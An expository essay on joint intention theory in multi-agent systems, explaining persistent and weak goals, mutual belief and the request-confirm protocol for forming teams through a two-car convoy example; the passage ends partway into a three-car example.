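# Joint intentions in agent teams: how a team commits to a task and comes to agree that it is over

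## What acting together means, and the notions it rests on

Joint intention theory is a formal account of what it takes for two or more agents to commit together to one activity. In this literature, an agent is anything with beliefs, goals and the power to act, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) sets out the theory. Its central claim is that a member who privately discovers that the task is finished, or that nobody can finish it, may not simply stop, but takes on a new commitment to bring the whole team to believe the same thing.

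### Traffic and convoys

Drivers on a busy road act at the same time, and signs and traffic rules coordinate what they do, but this is not teamwork. When some of them decide to travel somewhere as a convoy, the group seems to act as a single agent, with beliefs and intentions beyond those of its members. Neither coordination nor a common destination can explain the difference, since ordinary traffic is coordinated too, and thousands of drivers may head for the same stadium without doing anything together. Levesque and colleagues look for the difference in what the members believe and want, especially what they believe about each other. They hold that whatever is true of the team must reduce to the mental states of its members, without supposing that the group has a mind of its own.

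The working example is a convoy of two cars. Driver B does not know the way home. Driver A does, or thinks so, and the two agree that A will lead and B will follow until B knows the way. The task can therefore end miles from B's home, when B recognises the road. It can also fail, if A realises that he never knew where B lives. In both cases, one driver realises something that the other cannot observe.

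If two people are driving in convoy, with A leading and B following, we should expect A to signal when it is time to start. Both will try to stay within sight of each other, and neither will pull over without regard to the other. A will avoid anything that would make it impossible for B to follow. B will signal when he recognises the way, and until then A will assume that B is still behind. A and B need not agree on these points one by one. Levesque and colleagues treat them as consequences of acting together, so a definition of joint action is bad if it does not imply them. Two individual intentions do not guarantee this behaviour, even when each driver knows of the other's, because either driver may drop his own without telling the other.

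### Where the theory came from

The theory grew out of the study of language. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque wanted to explain speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as requesting or promising. The philosopher John Searle had listed the conditions under which an utterance counts as a request. *Speech Acts and Rationality* (Cohen and Levesque, 1985) derived those conditions from general principles of rational action, and *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication* (Cohen and Levesque, 1988) concluded that a theory of communication need not treat speech acts as basic. If that is right, an account of what agents believe, want and intend should already explain why they talk.

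An account of acting together needs a theory of intention, and Cohen and Levesque supplied one for the single agent in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They took their requirements from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an intention, unlike a desire, settles what the agent will do and gives later planning a starting point. An agent has to stick to its plans long enough to get something done, but still reconsider often enough to abandon plans that have become pointless. Cohen and Levesque's solution was to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal.

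*On Acting Together* extended this to groups, again with conversation in mind. People working together often say "uh-huh", "OK", "right" and "now", words that add almost nothing about the task. Levesque and colleagues read them as attempts to establish and maintain the beliefs that a joint intention requires. In a companion paper, *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, Levesque argued that existing theories of discourse, which explained utterances by the speakers' plans, could not by themselves account for even simple dialogues of this kind. In *Confirmations and Joint Action*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) applied the idea to the many confirmations that speakers had produced in an experiment.

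People join teams for some activities, such as tennis or a duet, because they cannot do them alone. Often, though, a team is only one of several ways to get what they want, and keeping the other members informed takes effort. Cohen and Levesque (1991) argued in *Teamwork* that, in return for this effort, members can share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

### Belief, goal and time

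The formal theory starts from two attitudes. (BEL x p) means that agent x believes p, and (GOAL x p) means that x has p as a goal. Both are defined using possible worlds, which here are complete courses of events, past and future. Agent x believes p when p is true in every world that x's beliefs don't rule out. These beliefs can be false, but they are idealized. Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent's beliefs never contradict each other and that every agent knows its own beliefs and goals perfectly. Unlike any person or machine, an agent in the theory also believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

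Goals work the same way with a smaller set of worlds. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005), a thesis that restates the 1990 logic and tries to repair it, describes an agent's goals as the alternatives the agent implicitly chooses. The agent must choose at least one world, and only from those it believes possible. "Goal" is therefore a technical term. If B believes that it will rain tonight, it rains in every world B can choose, so rain counts as one of B's goals. Only the further conditions on commitment below restore the everyday sense of wanting something.

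The same constraint means that an agent cannot keep a goal it believes will never be achieved, and the whole theory of teams depends on this. Suppose x comes to believe that p will never be true. Then p stays false in every world x considers possible, hence in every world x can choose, so x cannot have p as a goal. A driver who is convinced that he cannot lead B home therefore no longer has the goal of doing so, however loyal he is, and no definition of teamwork can require him to keep it.

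Three expressions deal with time. ◇p, read "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later point. □p, read "always p", means that p is true from now on, so □¬p means that p will never be true. (UNTIL p q) means that q stays true until p becomes true, with the condition that ends the period written first. More exactly, if any sequence of events leads to a moment when q is false, p must have become true by then. p may never become true, and q may remain true after p does.

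### Mutual belief

For a group one needs to say more than who believes what, because members act on their beliefs about each other. Let E p stand for "everyone in the group believes p". Then E E p means that everyone believes that everyone believes p, and one can go on adding levels. The group mutually believes p when every level holds:

E p ∧ E E p ∧ E E E p ∧ … without end.

Halpern and Moses build common knowledge this way in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), and Friedenberg and Halpern use the same construction for belief in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023). Levesque and colleagues write (MB x y p) for the mutual belief of two agents. The difference between knowledge and belief matters here because one can only know what is true, while a team can mutually believe that its task is done and be wrong.

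The first level can hold without the second. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them then says aloud that the instructor will be late again, no student learns anything new about the instructor, but now each knows that the others know, and knows that they know this of each other. (The encyclopedia uses "mutual knowledge" for the state before the remark, the first level only. Mutual belief in joint intention theory is the full, unending kind, which many authors call common belief.)

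A puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss shows that the higher levels of knowledge can change what people are able to do. In its smallest case, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father asks repeatedly whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already know p, that at least one of them is muddy, so E p holds. But as far as Alice knows, her own forehead could be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know p. E E p therefore does not hold, and as long as it doesn't, both children will answer "no" every time. If the father first announces to the two of them together that at least one is muddy, both still say "no" to the first question. Each then reasons that the other would have said "yes" on seeing a clean forehead, so both say "yes" to the second. Telling each child the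 same thing in private would not have helped them.

Suppose A and B are driving in convoy and each hears on the car radio that a bridge on their route has closed. Both believe it, but A does not know whether B was listening, so A cannot tell whether B will understand a sudden detour. A hoot and a hand signal that both recognise would do more than the separate radio reports to show each driver that the other knows. An endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs is a lot to ask, and whether real teams ever reach it or need to is disputed.

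### The individual persistent goal

A goal in the technical sense may vanish from one moment to the next. A commitment may not, and the theory expresses this by saying what has to happen before the agent can let go. Agent x has a persistent goal to achieve p, relative to a reason q, under three conditions: x believes that p is now false; x wants p to be true at some point; and x goes on wanting this until x believes that p is true, or that p will never be true, or that q is false. In symbols:

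(PGOAL x p q) = (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

Suppose B is out one evening without A and is committed to being home before midnight because guests are coming. Here p is "B is home before midnight" and q is "the guests are coming". B may stop trying once B believes that B is home, that getting home before midnight is impossible, or that the guests have cancelled. Being tired or getting a more attractive invitation does not release B. Because release depends on what B believes, B is still committed if the guests have cancelled but B has not heard, and is free if misinformed that they cancelled.

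The reason clause q affects how easily an agent can drop a commitment. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent fanatically committed if only success or impossibility can release it, and call a commitment relativized if it has a reason clause. Usually q is itself a larger goal. B wants to find the ring road in order to get home, and if B no longer wants to get home, B can stop looking for the ring road. Persistent goals therefore form chains in which each goal lasts only as long as the one above it.

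Commitment in this sense, unlike a bare goal, does not generally extend to foreseen side effects. If B has the goal of driving home and believes that driving home burns fuel, then burning fuel is also a goal of B's, since it happens in every chosen world. But B is not committed to burning fuel. If B comes to believe that the car can roll home downhill, B can drop that goal at once, without having burned any fuel, decided that burning it is impossible, or lost the reason for going home. Cohen and Levesque wanted this result because people do not intend every side effect they foresee. Creel adds that it does not hold perfectly, as Cohen and Levesque admitted.

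Cohen and Levesque offered the logic as a specification that a designer can use to judge whether an artificial agent behaves as a committed agent should. The agent need not reason in the logic, and the definition does not describe what goes through its mind. An agent can satisfy the UNTIL clause without having any belief about it, and Creel points out that it may therefore be mistaken about its own commitments.

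### Individual intention

An intention, finally, is a persistent goal about one's own action, with the requirement that one do the action knowingly:

(INTEND x a q) = (PGOAL x (DONE x [UNTIL (DONE x a) (BEL x (DOING x a))]?;a) q)

DONE means that x has just done the action a, and DOING means that x is doing it now. The question mark turns a statement into a test, so "p?;a" is the action a carried out with p true at the start. So x is committed to having done a while believing throughout that x was doing it. If B gets lost, turns at random and ends up outside the right house, B has driven the route home but has not fulfilled an intention to drive it. B may now drop that intention, since the larger goal behind it has been met.

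In the 1990 article on the single agent, as Creel reports the definition, the agent need only believe just before acting that the action is about to happen. *On Acting Together* requires the belief to last throughout the action. This changes little for one driver, since people rarely forget what they are doing halfway through, but it changes a good deal for two, because each can begin to wonder whether the other is still taking part.

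These definitions have known faults. Munindar Singh, whose criticism Creel sets out at length, showed that under them an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row. To have a persistent goal, an agent must believe that what it wants to be true is now false, but someone who has just knowingly turned left believes that "I have just knowingly turned left" is true. *On Acting Together* keeps this requirement, so the objection applies there too. Creel's remedy is to tie each intention to the action's intended result, since a woodcutter's second stroke has a different purpose from the first even if the movement is the same. The fault seems repairable, and it matters little for the convoy, which is one long action with a definite end.

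Singh's other, deeper objection is to a theorem of Cohen and Levesque. They had proved that whatever an agent is committed to will eventually come true if the agent's belief in success is never mistaken and the agent does not come to think the goal hopeless before dropping it. Singh took as his goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. Singh could meet every condition without doing anything, and the theorem would still imply that Kohl would get there. The problem is that the definition of a persistent goal does not require the agent to try, or to be able to succeed. Creel gives up the assumption behind the theorem, which was meant to rule out endless procrastination but does not. This matters for a team because B may be committed to telling A that the way is now familiar, yet the definition alone does not guarantee that B will ever sound the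 horn.

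## Joint commitment: a goal that no member can drop privately

Levesque and colleagues argue that two drivers, A and B, are not a team even if A intends to lead for as long as B follows, B intends to follow until he knows his way home, and they mutually believe all this. They define joint commitment to supply what is missing.

### Why two intentions do not make a convoy

The argument has four premises:

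1. A rational agent who comes to believe that a goal is achieved or impossible gives it up.
2. Either driver can come to believe this privately.
3. An individual intention leaves nothing behind when its holder drops it. In particular, it does not commit him to telling anyone.
4. Both drivers know all of this about each other.

If one driver makes a private discovery, the convoy breaks up badly, even though neither driver has gone back on anything he intended. Once A realises that he cannot lead B home, he no longer intends to, and he may speed away, leaving B puzzled. Once B recognises the road, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery without caring what A thinks.

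The convoy can also break up when neither driver has discovered anything, because each knows that the other might have. A makes a turn, and B wrongly concludes that A is lost and makes other plans for getting home. Or B pulls over with engine trouble, and A concludes that B knows the way and drives on. Even if A would stop whenever B did, B may not know this and may avoid pulling over for fear that A will misread it. The same doubt can arise about what each driver expects the other to expect, and so on without end. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

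They add that the arrangement fails even if both drivers are as considerate as possible, which seems too strong. If both were sure to sound the horn before leaving, and mutually believed this, B would know that a turn without the horn did not end the arrangement. But that assurance would be a further commitment beyond the intentions to lead and to follow, and it is the one the theory goes on to add. The argument therefore shows that the two intentions alone are not enough, but not that the assurance must be part of the definition of acting together, since a custom among drivers could also supply it.

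Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists similar failures among simulated helicopter pilots, computer programs that flew missions together in a military training simulator. In one case, the company's commander broke off an engagement with the enemy and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid, but did not tell the others, so the company planned a needless detour. These pilots followed coordination plans that programmers had written for particular situations, so the cases do not test the argument directly, but they show how easily designers overlook the need to tell the others that a task is over.

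Levesque and colleagues had in mind two existing accounts, one published in 1988 by the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, and the other by the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, whose work grew into the theory of SharedPlans. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, set out the essentials of Tuomela and Miller's analysis for two people. I have a "we-intention" to do something with you if I intend to do my part, believe that you will do yours, believe that you believe that I will do mine, and so on. These conditions don't cover what I must do if I drop the intention. Tuomela and Miller also require that I do my part in order for us to succeed in the whole action, but this does not keep the convoy together. A driver who thinks the convoy is impossible cannot drive in order for it to succeed, so this condition lapses along with his intention.

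Gold and Sugden make a different objection, that rivals seem to count as partners under the analysis. In the game of Hawk-Dove, two people in conflict over something valuable can each offer to share it (dove) or demand all of it and be ready to fight (hawk). Two doves get 2 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 3 and leaves the dove 0, and two hawks get −5 each. If both know that people in the first player's position almost always play hawk and people in the second player's position almost always play dove, each will intend his own part and hold the beliefs about the other that the analysis requires, though they are hardly acting as a team. Gold and Sugden conclude that one should study how people reach their intentions, and in particular whether they ask "what should we do?" Levesque and colleagues instead keep to beliefs and goals, and ask how these must develop over time.

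### Treating the team as one agent

If a convoy seems to act as a single agent, it is natural to take the definition of an individual's persistent goal and put the team in the agent's place. Mutual belief replaces belief, and a mutual goal replaces the goal:

(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (MG x y p))

where (MG x y p) = (MB x y (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p))

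In this first attempt, agents x and y have a joint persistent goal (JPG) to achieve p when they mutually believe that p is now false and that both want it to be true eventually. They must also go on mutually believing that both want it until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, the reason for the goal, no longer holds.

Levesque and colleagues credit Henry Kautz with the observation that shows why this fails. Suppose that A and B satisfy the definition when they set out. Ten miles on, A alone comes to believe that the convoy can never succeed, so he can no longer have its success as a goal. Since A knows his own goals, he no longer believes that he has this one, and so A and B no longer mutually believe that they both have it. But the UNTIL clause required that mutual belief to last until they mutually believed that the task was over, which they do not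 yet believe because B has noticed nothing. The UNTIL clause was therefore false when they set out. Since the definition required it to be true then, A and B did not satisfy the definition, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Under this definition, if A privately realises ten miles down the road that the task is hopeless, he and B were never committed. The definition can therefore apply only to the teams that need it least, those in which no member will ever privately learn that the task is hopeless.

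Levesque and colleagues say that private success causes the same trouble, though they work through only the case of impossibility. If p stays true once achieved, success does not produce a contradiction. "Eventually" includes the present, so B still counts as having ◇p as a goal when he believes p is already true. But this goal no longer requires B to do anything, and the definition does not require him to tell A.

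Stone (2005) presents the two failed proposals together in the lecture slides *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*. The first requires only that the members mutually know that each intends to do his part, which is too weak. The second also requires this mutual knowledge to last until they mutually know that the activity is over, which is too strong.

A team differs from a single agent because its members' beliefs can diverge. An individual who decides that a goal is impossible knows enough to give it up. When one member of a team decides this, the team has to give up the goal too, but the other members may not know that it has to. The team no longer mutually believes that the goal is achievable, but does not yet mutually believe that it isn't.

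Levesque and colleagues keep the team bound to the goal until its members mutually believe that the task is over, and they give whoever finds out first the goal of bringing about that mutual belief. If members could drop the goal as soon as mutual belief in it failed, any uncertainty about another member's state of mind would dissolve the agreement, which is how the original convoy broke up.

### The weak goal

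Members of such a team can no longer assume that everyone else is still pursuing p, since somebody may have found out that p is achieved or impossible and be about to report it. What they can assume of each other is a weak goal. Agent x has a weak goal towards p, relative to a teammate y, when one of three things is true:

(WG x y p) = [¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)]
∨ [(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))]
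∨ [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]

The top line is the ordinary case, in which x does not believe that p has been achieved and wants it to be. A is in this state while he leads. The middle line covers private success, in which x believes p is true and wants x and y to believe it mutually. B is in this state when he has recognised the road and is reaching for the horn. The last line covers private failure, as when A realises that he doesn't know where B lives and wants B to know this too.

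An agent can be in only one of these states at a time. The top line is false if x believes that p is true. It is also false if x believes that p will never be true, because x then cannot have ◇p as a goal. Since x's beliefs are consistent, x cannot believe both that p is true and that it never will be.

Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that this definition simplifies in several ways. If p can become false again after being achieved, x's goal should be mutual belief that p *had been* true. They also assume that an agent who comes to think p unachievable never changes its mind, and that the team can always reach the correct mutual belief. This excludes the case where a member learns both that p is impossible and that nobody can reach the rest of the team. Their joint persistent goals therefore apply only where the members will eventually agree on the task's status.

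The team can use the reason clause to get around this restriction, by choosing a q that becomes false on a certain date or when the members reach a disagreement they cannot resolve. Once they mutually believe that q is false, they have in effect agreed to end the commitment, whether or not p is possible.

Later papers use the term "weak achievement goal" (WAG) for the weak goal. Tambe traces this change to Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996).

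### The joint persistent goal

The final definition changes only the last part of the failed one. Let OVER stand for the three alternatives in the square brackets of that earlier definition. Then:

(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL OVER (WMG x y p))

where (WMG x y p) = (MB x y (WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p))

Agents x and y are jointly committed to p when three conditions hold. They mutually believe that p is now false. They mutually believe that both want p to become true. They will also go on mutually believing that each has at least a weak goal towards p, until they mutually believe that p has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. At the start, each actually has p as a goal. After that, each can count on the other to be either pursuing p or trying to report why they stopped.

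Kautz's case no longer produces a contradiction. When A privately learns that the convoy is impossible, he loses the goal of completing it but still has a weak goal, because he now wants B to know. B's belief that A has a weak goal is still true, and the UNTIL clause can hold throughout. The joint persistent goal itself stops holding when A learns this, because it requires him to want the convoy completed. The weak mutual goal lasts until A and B mutually believe that the convoy is impossible, and until then it commits A to informing B.

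Joint commitment also makes the misreadings much less harmful. When A takes a strange turn, B knows that A would want to tell him if the convoy were over, so without a signal he can keep following. If B hastily concludes that the convoy has become impossible, he must try to make this mutually believed before he can consider himself free, which gives A a chance to correct him.

However, the players in Hawk-Dove seem to satisfy this definition too. In this logic, whatever an agent believes will happen counts as one of its goals. If both players expect that one will play hawk and the other dove, both have that outcome as a goal in the technical sense, and they can mutually believe that they do until they have played. The definition does not require anyone to try to achieve the goal, a weakness that the Kohl example also exposed. It describes how a team's commitment can survive a private discovery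 better than it distinguishes a shared undertaking from an outcome that both parties merely expect.

### Why members are individually committed

Levesque and colleagues prove two theorems that connect the joint definition with the individual one. Both leave out the reason clause. Theorem 1 says that a joint commitment with only one member is an ordinary individual commitment:

(JPG x x p) ≡ (PGOAL x p)

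To see why, we can put x in both places. "Everyone believes p" then means that x believes p. Because x knows its own beliefs perfectly, the further levels (x believes that x believes p, and so on) add nothing, and mutual belief reduces to belief. Under the joint definition, x then believes p is false, wants it to be true, and will have a weak goal towards it until x believes it true or impossible. Until then, x holds neither belief, so the cases of private success and private failure don't apply and the weak goal must be an ordinary goal. An ordinary goal that lasts this long is a persistent goal. A lone agent has nobody to inform when it comes to believe that the task is over, because it is the whole team.

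Theorem 2 says that a joint commitment commits each of its members individually:

(JPG x y p) ⊃ (PGOAL x p) ∧ (PGOAL y p)

Since x and y mutually believe that p is false and that x wants p, x believes both. x is never wrong about its own goals, so it does want p. This goal also persists. At any later moment before x comes to believe that p is true or impossible, the two cannot mutually believe that the task is over, because mutual belief always includes x's own belief. The UNTIL clause therefore still applies, and x has a weak goal. Since x lacks the beliefs needed for private success or private failure, the weak goal can only be the real goal of achieving p. The same reasoning applies to y.

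So x may not drop the goal just because x suspects that y has dropped it, or that y suspects x of dropping it. Only a belief about the task itself can release x from pursuing the goal. The converse of the theorem does not hold, since two drivers can each be individually committed to completing the convoy without either being committed to telling the other when it is over.

Levesque and colleagues present Theorem 2 as an answer to a puzzle of Searle's. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (first published in 1990), Searle (2010) holds that a collective intention, such as "we intend to do such-and-such", is primitive and not a sum of individual intentions. Since only individuals act, he must explain where their individual intentions come from. Gold and Sugden report that Searle called them "derivative from" the collective intention and gave the example of Jones and Smith making a hollandaise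 sauce, with Jones stirring while Smith pours. Jones has in mind that "we" intend to make the sauce by means of his stirring, much as a person fires a gun by means of pulling the trigger. Gold and Sugden point out that this makes Jones's intention to stir a part of the collective intention, which is not quite the same as being derived from it.

Theorem 2 derives the individual commitments from the joint one without a primitive "we". A joint commitment is more than two individual commitments side by side, but its definition uses only what individuals believe and want. Part of this result is already in the definition, which states that both members want p. The proof adds that they must go on wanting it. Jones's derived commitment is to the sauce's getting made, whereas Searle's puzzle was about the intention Jones acts on, the intention to stir.

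### When one member learns that the reason has gone

The 1990 definition of a weak goal does not cover a member who privately learns that q is false. Suppose A and B are driving in convoy to B's house because friends are meeting there, and A alone gets a message that the friends have cancelled. The convoy is still possible and not yet complete. If A were committed only as an individual, relative to q (that the friends are coming), he could now stop.

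As a member of the team, A cannot drop the convoy. A and B do not yet mutually believe that q is false, so the UNTIL clause still requires A to have a weak goal. He believes neither that the convoy has succeeded nor that it is impossible, so his weak goal can only be the ordinary one of completing it. He must keep leading B to a gathering that he knows will not take place, and the definition does not give him the goal of telling B. If he drops the convoy anyway, he no longer has a weak goal, so the UNTIL clause is false and the two drivers were never jointly committed. This is the same contradiction as Kautz's, but it arises from a lapsed reason instead of an impossible goal.

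Smith and Cohen's weak achievement goal includes q and has a fourth alternative:

[(BEL x ¬q) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y ¬q))]

A may now give up the convoy, as long as he wants himself and B to mutually believe that the reason for it is gone. Tambe's description of the weak goal also treats a task that has become irrelevant like one that is achieved or unachievable.

With this addition the alternatives are no longer mutually exclusive, because a person can know that the friends have cancelled and still want to drive to B's house. As the formula stands, such a member can satisfy the definition by carrying on without mentioning the cancellation. This is harmless if B would also want to carry on, but B might have preferred to turn back.

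*Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 1998) gives an example of an agent that can drop a goal for such a reason without telling anyone. A bystander sees someone laden with packages struggling with a door and says "Let me help you." Suppose he is committed to opening the door only for as long as he believes the other person wants it open. If he comes to believe they don't, he can stop without saying so. The other person can also change their mind without telling him, and he need not report that he has succeeded. This is good enough for a door that both can see. Smith and colleagues call the commitment fragile, and say that agents should be reluctant to rely on one like it when the task takes significant time or resources. In such a task, the helper would want to know that the other person still wants the result, and the other person would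 want to know whether the helper had finished or given up.

### Joint intention

Joint commitment can be to any state of affairs, while joint intention concerns something that the members do together. Levesque and colleagues define it on the pattern of individual intention:

(JI x y a q) = (JPG x y (DONE x y AWARE?;a) q)

where AWARE = (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a)))

So x and y jointly intend to do a when they are jointly committed to having done it while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it together. A and B do not fulfill their joint intention if they drive the whole route in convoy but B spends one mile wondering whether A is still leading him or just driving. Similarly, a lone driver who gets home by accident has not fulfilled his intention to drive there.

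The joint action a usually consists of a part for each agent, done one after the other or at the same time. Both agents have committed to the whole of a, so each has a stake in the other's part and will not intentionally do anything that makes it impossible. If A gets through a junction and sees that B is stuck on the far side, A should want to go back and do its own part again, because it had committed to getting both of them through. Each agent must also allow for the other's actions in its plans, although only its own intentions lead it to act.

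Much of the signalling is needed to maintain mutual belief throughout the action. The agents need something like "Ready" at the start, so that both know the action has begun. If they take turns, each has to make sure the other knows when to start their turn.

A joint intention commits both agents to the shared goal, but it doesn't commit either one to doing its own part regardless of what the other does. Two people who jointly intend to lift a piano are committed to lifting it together. Neither intends to heave at one end if the other doesn't lift too, since that would achieve nothing. In some cases, such as a two-pronged attack, acting alone would be worse than doing nothing. An agent that finds out its partner's part is impossible may refuse to do its own part, even if it still could.

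Theorem 2 is therefore only a partial answer to Searle. Jones is individually committed to making the sauce, but his intention to stir does not follow from the joint intention by logic alone. He has to form that intention himself, presumably because he sees that Smith is ready to pour and that the sauce now needs stirring.

### Whether any suspicion destroys the commitment

Mutual belief makes joint commitment vulnerable to doubt. Levesque and colleagues themselves point out that if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. Indirect suspicion has the same effect. If I merely believe that you believe that I am suspicious, one of the endless levels of mutual belief has failed. By this definition, two states could sign a treaty that both mean to honour and still have no joint commitment because of a single doubt several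 levels up. Yet Smith and Cohen say that a team must hold together in the face of "individual doubt".

Distinguishing two doubts that B might have resolves part of the conflict. If B doubts that A still thinks the convoy is possible, B remains committed, because the weak goal allows for this. But if B doubts that A would tell him if it were impossible, he no longer believes that A has even a weak goal, and the mutual belief that the definition requires is gone. Because the UNTIL clause covers the whole period up to the end of the task, such a doubt halfway home also means that A and B were never jointly committed. The final definition therefore removes Kautz's backward-reaching result for private discoveries about the task but keeps it for distrust between partners.

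Levesque and colleagues accept the consequence, commenting "Sad, but true" on the treaty. An agreement between parties who distrust each other will not be robust in difficult situations, which is why most treaties depend on ways of checking that each side is complying. Their account is meant to state what true commitment is, and they do not claim to show how to recognise a truly committed partner or avoid deception.

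Levesque and colleagues also defend the persistence that joint commitment demands. Their definition implies that B should keep following even if he believes that A is about to explain why the convoy is over. They give two reasons why this is rational. The first is that B can rely on A to tell him if he is wasting his time. The second is that the collective effort would fall apart if members quit at the first sign of doubt. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose what is best for themselves and end up with a result that neither wants.

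The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is loose. In that game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, so even complete confidence in a partner gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate. B, who wants to get home, does better by following as long as A keeps leading. His problem is therefore one of assurance, which the first of the two reasons addresses directly. But that reason explains only why B should persist once he trusts A to speak up, and it gives a suspicious B no reason to start trusting. The authors' reply is defensible as a definition, because a partner who might leave without saying so is not a partner in their sense. It is less convincing as a description of actual teams, many of which presumably keep going with some doubt about their members.

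## Entering a joint commitment: request and confirmation

The definition of a joint persistent goal describes a team that already exists. Two drivers have such a goal only if they mutually believe that both want the convoy to succeed, but Levesque and colleagues give no procedure for arriving at that belief. If each driver privately decided to travel in convoy with the other, they would still not be a team, because neither would know what the other had decided. Smith and Cohen supplied a procedure in 1996, in which one agent makes a request and the other confirms it.

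Smith and Cohen were writing for designers of software agents. KQML, then the most developed language for messages between such agents, sorted messages into types but did not define precisely what each type meant, so two designers could not be certain that they understood a message the same way. Smith and Cohen proposed to define each type by what it contributes to building, maintaining or disbanding a team.

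### Speech acts as attempts

Speakers do not control what their words achieve. Someone asked to close a door may understand the request perfectly well and still leave the door open. Smith and Cohen therefore define every speech act as an attempt, which has a goal φ and a more modest result ψ that the speaker insists on:

(ATT x e φ ψ) = [(BEL x ¬φ) ∧ (GOAL x e;φ?) ∧ (INT x e;ψ?)]?;e

"e;φ?" means that event e happens and φ is true afterwards, and INT stands for intention. So x does e while believing that φ is false, wanting e to bring φ about, and intending e to achieve at least ψ.

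The two results differ in what x must do after a failure. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone asking another person to open a door. If the other person refuses, the speaker may ask again, try something else or give up, because getting the door open was only the goal. If the speaker believes that the other person did not hear or understand, the speaker must try again, because being understood was the minimum.

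### A commitment that comes before the team

Someone who asks for help and then finds that the job is already done ought to say so, even if nobody has yet agreed to help. The weak goal cannot guarantee this. It describes what an agent wants at one moment, and it lasts only because the UNTIL clause of a joint persistent goal requires it to. Before the joint goal exists, there is no such clause. Smith and Cohen's remedy is the persistent weak achievement goal (PWAG), which turns each alternative of their weak achievement goal into a commitment:

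(PWAG x y p q) = [¬(BEL x p) ∧ (PGOAL x p)] ∨ REPORT(p) ∨ REPORT(□¬p) ∨ REPORT(¬q)

where REPORT(r) = (BEL x r) ∧ (PGOAL x ◇(MB x y r))

An agent x with a persistent weak achievement goal (PWAG) toward y is committed to achieving p. If x learns that p has been achieved or is impossible, or that the reason q no longer holds, x is instead committed to making that mutually believed with y. Agent x can have a PWAG even if y has agreed to nothing. Once a joint persistent goal exists, each member also has a PWAG.

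### Request, confirm and refuse

When x asks y to do an action a, x must at least get y to believe that they mutually believe that x has a PWAG towards y doing a. The goal is that y eventually does a, and does so because it has its own PWAG, for which x's commitment is the reason. If x asked y to open a door and y opened it by accidentally leaning on it, the request would not have achieved its goal.

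The commitments form a chain. Suppose A asks B to fetch a rope because A wants to tow a car. A's commitment depends on the plan to tow the car, and B's depends on A's commitment. If A withdraws the request, B's reason for fetching the rope is gone.

Smith and Cohen assume that agents are sincere, meaning that an agent who wants another to believe something wants the other to know it, and only true things can be known. A sincere agent can still be mistaken. They derive from this that an agent making a request has the commitment that the request conveys. The requester is therefore already treating the other agent as a teammate and must tell it about a change of mind. Smith and colleagues contrast this with the request that FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defines in its agent language. That definition covers only the requester's intentions, and a requester who drops them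 need not tell anyone.

Agent y confirms x's request by asserting that it has a PWAG to do a, relative to x's PWAG, and refuses by asserting that it will never have one. Smith and Cohen's main theorem about forming teams is that if x and y mutually know that x has made a request and y has confirmed it, they have a joint persistent goal that y do a, relative to x's PWAG. Both are committed to the result, although only y is to act.

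They also offer a proof that a refusal releases the requester because it makes the requester's goal impossible. The proof needs qualifying because, as Smith and colleagues point out, an agent that refuses may still do the action for its own reasons. The refusal rules out only that y will do a as x's teammate, which is enough to defeat the request as they define it.

### The protocol for a whole team

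Smith and Cohen's theorem covers two agents. Tambe extended the exchange to larger teams and named it the establish-commitments protocol:

1. The leader asks the whole team to take on a task p. The leader now has a PWAG, so it must pursue p, tell the others if it learns that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and repeat the request if it did not get through. The others are not yet bound to anything.
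2. Each member confirms or refuses. Members who confirm take on the same duties as the leader, including the duty to repeat a confirmation that did not arrive. Members who refuse, or have not yet answered, have no duties.
3. If every member confirms, the team has a joint persistent goal. From then on, the members are bound to the task or to reporting on it until they mutually believe that it is over.

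The protocol relies on members answering a request, but the definitions do not oblige them to. Smith and Cohen defend the requester's early commitment as practical because the requester can assume that a confirmation or refusal will follow. If neither comes, the requester could remain committed indefinitely to a team that never forms. For a similar exchange that begins with an offer, Smith and colleagues set a time limit and treat silence as a refusal.

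Suppose A, B and C are driving in convoy and keep in touch by radio. A, some way ahead, finds a fallen tree across the road and asks B and C to help clear it. The task is to clear the road, and the reason is that they need to get through tonight.

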